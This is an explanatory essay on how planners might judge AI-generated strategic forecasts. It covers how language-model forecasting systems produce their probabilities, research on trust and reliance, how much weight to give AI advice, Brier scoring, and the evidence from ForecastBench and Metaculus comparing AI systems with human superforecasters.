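# Trusting and Understanding AI-Generated Strategic Forecasts

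## What AI systems now give to planners

A strategic forecast estimates the probability of an event that an organisation would have to plan for, such as a blockade, a change of government or a new regulation. Human analysts used to write all such forecasts, but companies and researchers have now built systems that produce them with large language models. These models learn from very large amounts of text and are also used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A planner types in a question about the future and gets back a probability, usually with some pages of reasons. The models can also write stories of any length about how the future might unfold.

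Forecasting by computer is much older than this, but it mostly meant fitting statistical models to tables of past data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025), a technical report from the hedge fund Bridgewater, contrasts that with judgmental forecasting, which draws on news, documents and experience. In the report's example, a firm wants to know whether a property will gain value. A statistical model can use the prices of similar buildings, but it can't easily use a news report that a nearby building has begun to tilt, although anyone who reads the report will lower their estimate. Questions about blockades and coups mostly call for judgmental forecasting, because they have few precedents and a great deal of news coverage, which language models can read.

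### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between a forecast, a scenario and a plan. A ministry imports its country's grain through a strait, and an AI system puts the probability that the strait closes within a year at 20%. This is a forecast, which gives a probability for a stated outcome by a stated date. The system can also write three pages on how the strait closes, in which a fishing crew is arrested, a naval exercise runs too long, and insurers withdraw their cover. Those pages are a scenario, a story meant to be plausible, with no probability attached. Buying a grain reserve is a plan, and it can be sensible even if the strait stays open, just as fire insurance can be sensible in a year without a fire.

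Sellers do not always keep the words apart. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes one company's product as "likely scenarios" of coming regulation. "Likely" is already a claim about probability, and a buyer should ask for the number. (Whether a scenario without one is evidence of anything is a separate problem.)

People can check a forecast only if it names an outcome, a date and a rule for deciding whether the outcome happened. "The strait will become more dangerous" can never turn out wrong. "The strait will close within a year" is better, but people could still disagree about what counts as closed, so suppose the ministry counts the strait as closed if the port authority's log shows no grain ship passing for thirty days in a row. Whether it will close for a week is a different question, with a higher probability. Even careful question writers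 make mistakes. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, estimates that the forecasting website Metaculus has to annul roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other defects.

The rule for settling a forecast question can also affect the probability a system gives. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Three of its four reasons concerned viruses, schedules and whether people would bother to use the treatments. The fourth was that the country has no routine count of colds, so nobody might be able to demonstrate a halving even if it happened. Part of the gap between 7% and 100% therefore reflects record-keeping rather than doubt that colds will halve. A ministry using such forecasts needs a settling rule that tracks the outcome it cares about.

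Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,648 large company takeovers announced between 2022 and 2025, of which 84% closed on the announced terms. Someone who knows only that a new deal has been announced should start near 84% and adjust as the details come in. A base rate for the closure of a strait is harder to find. The ministry could count the years in which comparable straits closed, but reasonable people will disagree about which straits are comparable.

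A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% chance happens. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts, because a 20% forecast allows for either outcome and a single event cannot show whether it was right.

A superforecaster is a person whose scored record places them among the most accurate human forecasters. Subject experts often do not qualify. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Superforecasters have become the usual benchmark for AI systems, several of which have probably matched them on ForecastBench,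 a prominent test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### How a system arrives at its number

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, places forecasting systems on a scale. The simplest systems, at the bottom, use one prompt and one reply. Agents, near the top, are language models that choose their own next action, such as another search, and so decide which evidence to collect. The better-documented recent systems are high on the scale and follow mostly the same steps.

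These systems begin by splitting the question into smaller ones. Cassi, the company whose system led the test just mentioned, has its software generate sub-questions and search queries, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Jajal and colleagues fixed the split in advance, after months of work with takeover specialists. Each of their twelve research agents covers one aspect of a deal, such as antitrust risk, financing, or who owns the shares. For the strait, the sub-questions might be whether either coastal state has threatened shipping, what insurers now charge, and how earlier disputes ended.

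The system then searches for information. Alur and colleagues let each agent choose its queries based on what earlier ones returned, and found that this worked better than a fixed batch of searches. A search can cover many sources quickly. The forecast about colds cited 212 and took five minutes. But information the search misses cannot affect the forecast. Jajal and colleagues traced most of their system's largest errors to missing information rather than faulty reasoning, though they had barred it from the open web to keep the test valid.

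The model then drafts the forecast several times. Drafts vary because one run may miss a key article, another may use the wrong base rate, and language models produce text with some randomness. Alur and colleagues use ten drafts, each with its own research. Jajal and colleagues use five, all written from the same research file, so a gap in the file presumably affects all five.

Jajal and colleagues combine the five drafts by taking their median. The Bridgewater group found the plain average surprisingly hard to improve on. When they had another model read all the drafts and settle on a figure, the result was worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. A supervisor with a narrower task did help. It looks for points on which the drafts disagree, runs searches to settle them, and proposes a new figure, which replaces the average only when the supervisor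 rates its own confidence as high.

The last change to the number involves no reading at all. Language models hedge towards 50%. In an illustration that Alur and colleagues give, an event with a true probability of 85% gets 60%. Rewording the instructions did little to cure this, so they pass the combined probability *p* through a formula, a form of what statisticians call Platt scaling, that pushes it away from the middle. It takes the odds, meaning the chance for divided by the chance against, and raises them to the power √3, about 1.73:

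new odds = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^√3

If the ministry's system works this way and its drafts on the strait average 31%, the odds are 0.31/0.69, or 0.45. Raising them to the power 1.73 gives 0.25, or one to four, so the ministry reads a forecast of 20%.

The formula helps on average if the drafts are on the right side of 50%, but it makes the error larger if they are on the wrong side. Alur and colleagues took the exponent √3 from earlier work to avoid tuning the system to their own test questions. An exponent of 2.27 would have scored best on those questions, by a modest margin, and it would turn the same 31% into 14%. That is six percentage points lower than the ministry's forecast with √3, though the evidence about ships is the same.

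Such steps are common. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, includes a survey of people who built bots for its autumn 2025 tournament. Among the prize-winners, 86% combined several forecasts and 38% kept their probabilities within set limits. These are the builders' own reports, and the field changes a lot in a year, but there is little sign that serious entrants have gone back to relying on a single forecast.

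### Where the reasons come from

The rationale, the written reasons that come with a forecast, can mislead readers, who naturally take it as an explanation of how the system reached the number. In the takeover system, the probability is the median of the probabilities in five drafts from a model that Jajal and colleagues trained on past deals. Each draft also contains a report. A different model, GPT-5, checks inconsistencies in the five reports against the source documents and writes the single report that the analyst sees. That report rests on the same research as the probability and will usually point the same way, but no step derives one from the other.

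The gap is easier to see in the strait forecast. If the ministry's rationale comes from the drafts, the model wrote it before the correction, to support a figure of about 31%. An official who searches the rationale for the reason the figure fell to 20% will not find it, because the drop came from an exponent applied in the correction.

Some researchers want to design systems that close this gap. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) argues that forecasting agents collect a great deal of evidence and then fold it into a narrative, with no calculation that a reader could follow from the evidence to the probability. It proposes forming a base probability and then updating it factor by factor. In *LEAP* (2026), the language model judges each item of evidence separately and an explicit probability model combines the judgments, so a reader can inspect what each item contributed. Both are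 research proposals from September 2026, and commercial products may not work like either of them.

### Who uses them

Low prices explain much of the interest in AI forecasts. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A planner can therefore ask about fifty risks instead of one.

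Use by investors is the best documented. Jajal and colleagues say they deploy their system to support analysts and portfolio managers. Because they both built the system and use it, this shows that people use the forecasts, but it is not independent evidence of the forecasts' value. FutureSearch likewise bets its own money on its forecasts.

Outside finance, accounts of what AI forecasting systems give planners come from the systems' sellers. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that Mantic, a London start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation in its sector may develop and has worked for the British government. The article quotes only founders of forecasting companies and does not say which government department Mantic worked for or what question it worked on. A month earlier, CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026)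 reported a claim by an investor on Mantic's board that companies and government agencies had shown interest and that some had already integrated its AI. Mantic declined to name its customers, and the "some" could all be companies.

The defence market looks similar from outside. Janes, a supplier of defence data, has announced a product for defence and intelligence organisations that combines its records of military units with AI-driven forecasts from the firm Seerist. The New Lines Institute's *AI start-up partners with policy think tank to launch customizable geopolitical risk* (2025) announced a forecasting and simulation platform that governments, among others, could adapt to their needs. These announcements show that firms hope to sell to ministries and armed forces, but not whether a ministry has ever acted on a forecast. The British government's use of software from the company Altana,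 which IT Brief UK covered in June 2025, is closer to the grain ministry's problem, but the software gives officials analysis of supply chains rather than the probability that one will break.

None of these accounts quotes an official or an officer who has used a forecast. This is weak evidence about how widely forecasts are used, since intelligence services seldom publicize their tools and a hedge fund with a good forecast has good reason to keep it secret. But a ministry considering such a system will need grounds for trusting it other than the testimony of other ministries.

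### The grain ministry's decision

The invented ministry gets all its grain through one strait and must decide now whether to buy a reserve for 12 million. If the strait closes within the year, the country loses 80 million without the reserve and avoids that loss entirely with it. If the strait stays open, the 12 million is lost. The AI system has given the ministry its 20% forecast, a rationale of a page or two, and the three-page scenario with the fishing crew and the insurers. The officials have read all of it, and the scenario is the part they remember.

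They could ask for the number alone, but Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter essay whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that decision-makers find a lone probability hard to use. They also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so, and AI systems can answer such questions far more cheaply than a panel of people can. The ministry needs those answers, but it also has to judge them. The reasons may come from a different step than the number, and the story came with no number at all. Before deciding whether to spend the 12 million, the ministry therefore has to ask when a planner may rely on what such a system delivers, and which parts of that output are evidence about the strait.

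## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, reliance is something a person does, and either can occur without the other. One official at the grain ministry may think highly of the AI system but still use her own estimate of the risk. Another may distrust the system but copy its 20% estimate into his briefing because the minister wants a figure by noon. Neither trust nor reliance shows whether the system is trustworthy, which for a forecasting system mostly means being accurate on questions like the one at hand.

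Research on automation drew these distinctions before language models existed. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called excessive reliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect of a useful one "disuse". John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you have something to lose. They wanted trust to match what the machine can do, because too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse.

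Both over-reliance and under-reliance on automated systems have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

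How much people say they trust AI is a poor predictor of which error they will make. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. Yet when an AI gave them wrong advice, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. A ministry that surveys its staff about their trust in a forecasting system will therefore learn little about how they use it.

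### Measuring reliance on a forecast

In most recent experiments, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and may then revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which worked this way. The initial answer matters because a person who already agreed with the AI has not relied on it. Several newer measures therefore look only at cases where the two disagreed. They track how often people switched when the AI was right and how often they kept their own answer when the AI was wrong. Someone who does well on both can tell good advice from bad, which much of this research now calls appropriate reliance.

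This works for tasks where each piece of advice is clearly right or wrong, such as spotting a tumour. A 20% forecast is neither, because it allows for either outcome. So even after the year is over, nobody can classify the official's response as following good advice or bad advice.

What an experimenter can measure is how far the forecast moved her. The usual quantity is the weight on advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

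Suppose the official puts the chance of closure at 10%, sees the AI's forecast of 20% and moves to 14%. She has moved four of the ten percentage points between her estimate and the AI's, so she has given the AI a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored its forecast, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

The measure works only if the official writes down her own estimate before she sees the AI's. It is also unreliable when the two estimates are close. An official who starts at 19%, sees 20% and settles on 21% has a weight of 2, even though she moved only two points. Researchers therefore need many questions per person or many people. To judge whether a weight of 0.4 was too low, the ministry also needs to know how much weight the AI deserved.

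### How much weight the AI deserves

Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither the official nor the AI is too high or too low on average. Let *h* be the official's typical error and *a* the AI's, each measured as a distance from the true probability, and let *c* be the covariance of the two errors, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. (Strictly, *h* and *a* are root-mean-square errors, so large misses count for more.) If she gives the AI weight *w*, her final estimate is (1 − *w*) times her own plus *w* times the AI's, and its average squared error is

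(1 − *w*)²*h*² + *w*²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*c*

Plotted against *w* this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero, which gives the best weight:

*w* = (*h*² − *c*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*c*)

If the official is typically off by 20 points and the AI by 10, and their errors are independent, then *c* is zero and the best weight on the AI's forecast is 400/500, or 0.8. She should have moved from 10% to 18%, which could well change the decision about the reserve. Including her own view still helps a little, since the blend has a typical error of 8.9 points, compared with the AI's 10. The weight of 0.4 that she gave the AI would leave her with a typical error of 12.6 points.

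Now suppose that the errors correlate at 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100, and the best weight on the AI's figure becomes 300/300 = 1, so the official should adopt that figure and discard her own. Her estimate is as accurate as before, but it was useful only because its errors partly cancelled the AI's. At this correlation, the cancelling no longer makes up for the extra error her estimate adds.

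Forecasters who read the same sources can make correlated errors. If the official based her 10% on the news reports and insurers' bulletins that the AI's search also found, a misleading report would have misled them both. Their agreement would then be weak confirmation, and if they disagree, she has little reason to average the two forecasts. She can add information the AI has not seen, perhaps from a diplomatic cable or a call to the port authority, so it is more useful for her to ask what she knows that the AI didn't than whether she finds its 20% plausible.

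The same calculation favours her when she is the more accurate forecaster. If the typical errors were reversed, at 10 points for her and 20 for the AI, the best weight on the AI would be 0.2 with independent errors and zero with a correlation of 0.5. Shared sources tend to correlate the errors, which shifts the best weight towards the more accurate party. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, whatever the correlation.

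The formula seems to need quantities that no one can observe, because no one sees the true probability of a closure. There is a way round this. Subtract the AI's estimate from the official's and the true probability drops out, so the average squared gap between the two estimates, *D*, equals *h*² + *a*² − 2*c*. The difference *h*² − *a*² shows up as the difference between their Brier scores on the same questions (the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome), because chance in the outcomes adds the same amount to both. With a little algebra the best weight becomes

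*w* = ½ + (*h*² − *a*²) / 2*D*

In the example with independent errors, the official's Brier score is 0.03 worse than the AI's and *D* is 0.05, which again gives 0.8. A ministry that logs both sets of forecasts can calculate this once it knows the outcomes of enough of the events.

The estimates may not be unbiased, as the formula assumes. The Bridgewater group found that language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so a system that doesn't correct for this will give estimates that are too high for rare events. Errors near 0% are also lopsided, since an estimate of 3% can be 20 points too low but not 20 points too high. The formula therefore shows only roughly how large the weight should be and whether shared sources raise or lower it.

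### Too little reliance and too much

The best-known evidence of under-reliance comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants could tie their pay either to a statistical algorithm's future predictions or to a human forecaster's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The explanation that Dietvorst and colleagues give is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many used no algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. (Firms that forecast well may differ in other ways too.)

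Investors similarly place less trust in forecasts made with AI. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 participants in the United States, who had money at stake. Participants saw a forecast that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would return 5% over the next twelve months. They moved their own expectations towards it, but less so when the analyst had used AI, and they rated such forecasts as less credible. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), participants believed human analysts most, then analysts working with AI, then AI alone. Replacing "AI" with the more familiar "ChatGPT" did not help, and according to the news site Scoop, participants distrusted those forecasts perhaps even more.

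In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

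Automation bias is too much reliance on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

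However, those percentages count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance but not how much of it was excessive. Excessive reliance is also hard to define in this design because Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct. The AI was therefore right about half the time, even when the instructions described it as extensively tested. On a two-way question, such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss and should be given no weight, but the participants had no way of knowing this.

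In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues report far more under-reliance on AI advice than over-reliance, but their figures probably overstate the under-reliance. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected right advice in 44.4%. For the public, the figures were 9.0% and 45.1%. (The 8% and 18% given earlier for following wrong advice are higher because they cover only the trials with wrong advice.) The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so their total seems to include trials in which the participant had already given the answer that the AI then recommended. If so, participants who were already right, received right advice and kept their answer would count as having rejected it.

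The finding that the cadets followed wrong advice less often is more solid, but it doesn't establish that military training was the cause. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public sample and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what participants had seen. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while people who meet an algorithm for the first time can judge it only by its reputation. This matters for forecasts because even a perfectly calibrated system will regularly look wrong. Whenever an event it put at 20% happens, the forecast will look like a miss to an official who remembers the low probability. A ministry could trust the system too much at first and then ignore it after the first surprise, even though its accuracy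 hasn't changed.

People may also trust an aid too much after a long run without surprises. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People presumably stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

The studies also compare different things. Stradi and Verdickt compared AI with human analysts, Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with another person, and Horowitz and Kahn looked at whether people would abandon an answer of their own. None of these comparisons shows whether people gave the advice the right weight. Someone who gives a person's advice a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's 0.4 shows what this literature calls algorithm appreciation, but if the best weight for the algorithm's advice is 0.8, they are still giving it only half the weight they should. Likewise,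 investors who discount an AI's stock forecast may be making no mistake if the AI forecasts stocks poorly.

Confidence in one's own ability also affects reliance on AI advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, against 18% of those with a perfect practice score. Switching less is sensible if the confidence is earned. Officials who have spent twenty years on shipping may be sure of themselves without ever having had their forecasts scored, and I suspect they give a good system too little weight. A junior official with a deadline and no estimate of his own is more likely to copy the system's number. Both claims are extrapolations, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and identifying aircraft silhouettes is very different from making decisions about a grain reserve.

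### Calling in a second official

Few ministries have the scored records that the best-weight formula needs. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that works without such records. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer is final, and if not, a second person decides. At least one person has therefore endorsed every final answer, which matters to an organisation that has to account for its decisions.

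Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three cases:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

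The total is 82.6%, better than the AI alone or a majority vote of three people, which would reach 78.4%. The tree also needs fewer people, with an average of 1.38 per question, compared with 2.42 for a vote that calls in the third person only to break a tie.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, two of which consisted of geopolitical questions. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition supplied 52 questions with answers from 111 people, and the machine was a statistical model of past trends. The tree beat the three-person vote by 10.4 percentage points. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, with 500 people and a language model from 2024, the tree beat the vote by 4.5 points. But the tree was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets, including the other four, which ranged from skin cancer to deepfake videos.

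Correlated errors are part of the reason, since people and machines tended to get the same questions wrong. The machine's higher accuracy also matters. If people are right 70% of the time, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone once the AI passes about 84%, even if all errors are independent. The reason to choose the tree over a good AI is then accountability rather than accuracy. There is a stronger case for choosing the tree over a committee. In five of the six datasets, people's answers correlated more with one another than with the machine's, so a second colleague who reads the same cables may add less than the AI does.

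The grain ministry could not use the procedure exactly as published, because Berger and colleagues converted every human forecast into a yes or a no at a threshold of 50%. The official's 10% is therefore a "no". If the AI's 20% also counts as a "no", nobody calls a second official, despite the gap between 10% and 20%. The ministry would do better to set the threshold at the probability where buying the reserve becomes worthwhile, and call a second official whenever the first official and the AI fall on opposite sides of it. Berger and colleagues varied the machine's threshold but kept the human one at 50%, so this version is untested.

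To get the result that Berger and colleagues measured, the ministry would also have to ask the second official for her estimate before telling her about the disagreement, which is not how ministry reviewers usually work. In the reanalysis, the person who broke the tie had answered alone, without knowing that anyone disagreed. An official who already knows that the machine's forecast was 20% and her colleague's was 10% is likely to pick a side or settle on 15%.

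## What a forecasting record can show

The grain ministry has few scored forecasts of its own, but the companies selling AI systems have thousands, and they offer the scores as the main reason to rely on their products. To judge such a record, a buyer needs to know how the scoring works and how many forecasts it takes before a good score means much.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

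Squaring the gap rewards honesty. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster can't expect to improve the score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from chance, and even a forecaster who knows the true probability can't avoid it. It is 0.16 for an event with a 20% chance but only about 0.02 for one with a 2% chance. A seller can therefore get an impressive Brier score by picking questions whose answers are nearly certain. Astral Codex Ten points out that a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of people whose ability we already have some sense of, such as members of the public or CIA analysts.

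Good calibration isn't enough either. Suppose two forecasters each give probabilities for the closure of 100 different straits, and 20 of the straits close. The first forecaster says 20% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.16. The second says 80% for 20 of the straits, of which 16 close, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 close, and gets a score of 0.07. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second discriminates between straits that will close and straits that won't.

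If every strait carried the grain ministry's costs, a planner with only the first forecaster would have to treat all 100 alike. Buying reserves for all of them would cost 1,200 million, and buying none would lose 1,600 million. With the second forecaster, the planner could spend 240 million on reserves for the 20 straits at 80% and lose 320 million on the four closures among the rest. The total would be 560 million, which is 640 million less than buying reserves for every strait.

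The Brier score counts both qualities. For forecasts grouped by their stated probability,

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − discrimination

where *b* is the share of all the events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency within each group, and discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and *b*. In the example *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.16 and neither forecaster has any calibration error. The second forecaster's discrimination is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.09, which takes her from 0.16 to 0.07.

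Calibration is much easier to repair than the ability to tell risky cases from safe ones. The formula that Alur and colleagues apply to their combined forecasts pushes probabilities away from 50% but leaves their order unchanged. It can correct a system that hedges too much, but a system that can't tell a dangerous strait from a safe one needs more information. A seller who advertises only good calibration hasn't shown that the system can make such distinctions.

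### How slowly a record accumulates

If a calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 25 independent events, 5 of them should happen, give or take 2 (the standard deviation, √(25 × 0.2 × 0.8)). Seven events would be an ordinary result if the true probability were 20%, but it would also be ordinary if it were 30%, which would produce 7.5 events on average. Exactly 7 events are only about one and a half times as probable at 30% as at 20%, so the result would be very weak evidence about which figure was right.

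With 100 forecasts, the expected counts are 20, give or take 4, and 30, give or take 4.6, so a reader can usually tell the two possibilities apart. But a ministry that asks about one strait once a year would wait a century for 100 answers. A usable record has to pool many different questions, and the ministry then has to assume that skill on those questions carries over to its strait. Pooling also helps only to the extent that the events are independent. One regional war could settle 25 questions about shipping, and those 25 forecasts would then provide little more evidence than one.

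Comparing two forecasters takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because much of the luck affects them equally. Metaculus compares people with AI this way. ForecastBench, the test behind the best-known claim of parity between the two, has to use a less direct method.

### The parity claim on ForecastBench

ForecastBench consists of questions about events that have not happened yet. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that the leading system, from Cassi, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally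 accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

A high p-value doesn't establish that two forecasters are equally good, since a test with too few questions will fail to distinguish almost any pair. The Institute wrote that the results fitted parity better than they fitted AI being ahead, and that they could shift as more questions resolved. It gave particular weight to the market questions, where Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, because these often concern one-off events. On the database questions, a language model has the advantage of looking up a lot of data quickly.

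The superforecasters and Cassi answered different questions. Dominus (2026) gives the details in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. To compare them with systems that answered other questions later, the Institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's score on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on its own questions, is −0.0220.

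The comparison therefore uses the market price as its baseline, and it assumes that beating that price was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because bots now trade on them, the adjustment underrates the newer systems. The Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

Comparing the published scores across dates can also be misleading. ForecastBench converts the adjusted scores into an index on which constant 50% forecasts get 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that in the spring, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI scored 75.8. By August, the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi was at 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though they had made no new forecasts, because the conversion includes the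 average difficulty of all the market questions so far, and that average had risen by more than a third.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are hard to dismiss. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, complains that the human baseline is two years old and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It cites controlled experiments in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. The Institute lists the age of the baseline among its own caveats, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. By early December it had apparently published no results from that round.

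A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. Both complaints are fair, because the median of people working alone is more accurate than a typical superforecaster and probably less accurate than a team that discusses its forecasts.

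The choice of questions is a more serious problem for a planner. Good Judgment quotes two of the Institute's examples of market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from a sports or climate database, and they have little in common with a new dispute between two coastal states. Superforecasters raised similar doubts in a survey the Institute published in February 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one of them added that if enough AI entries were tested every two weeks, an entry would eventually pass the human mark by chance.

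### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus's tournaments meet several of these objections, because people and bots answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question, saw one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots could answer only in the last hour and a half of that time and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the season's other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

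The score on each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probabilities that the teams gave to what in fact happened. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. In the table, the third column converts each season's average into the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 50%. The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus's Ben Wilson published on 1 December.

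| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 50% | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that professionals led by a large margin. The two seasons published since have removed most of that margin. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or 47.6% to 51.2% in the table's terms. That interval still makes a gap like the one in 2025 unlikely. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger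 margin.

These results come from a team of ten bots, but a ministry would normally buy one system. Metaculus calculates that the best single bot in the spring scored −4.51 against the professionals. According to Wilson, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot that season, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. The claim that AI forecasts as well as professionals is therefore true of the leading systems but not of the average one, so a buyer should ask for the record of the exact system on offer.

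The spring bots were slightly ahead on questions with a numerical answer and slightly behind on yes-or-no questions like the one about the strait, but Metaculus advises against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples.

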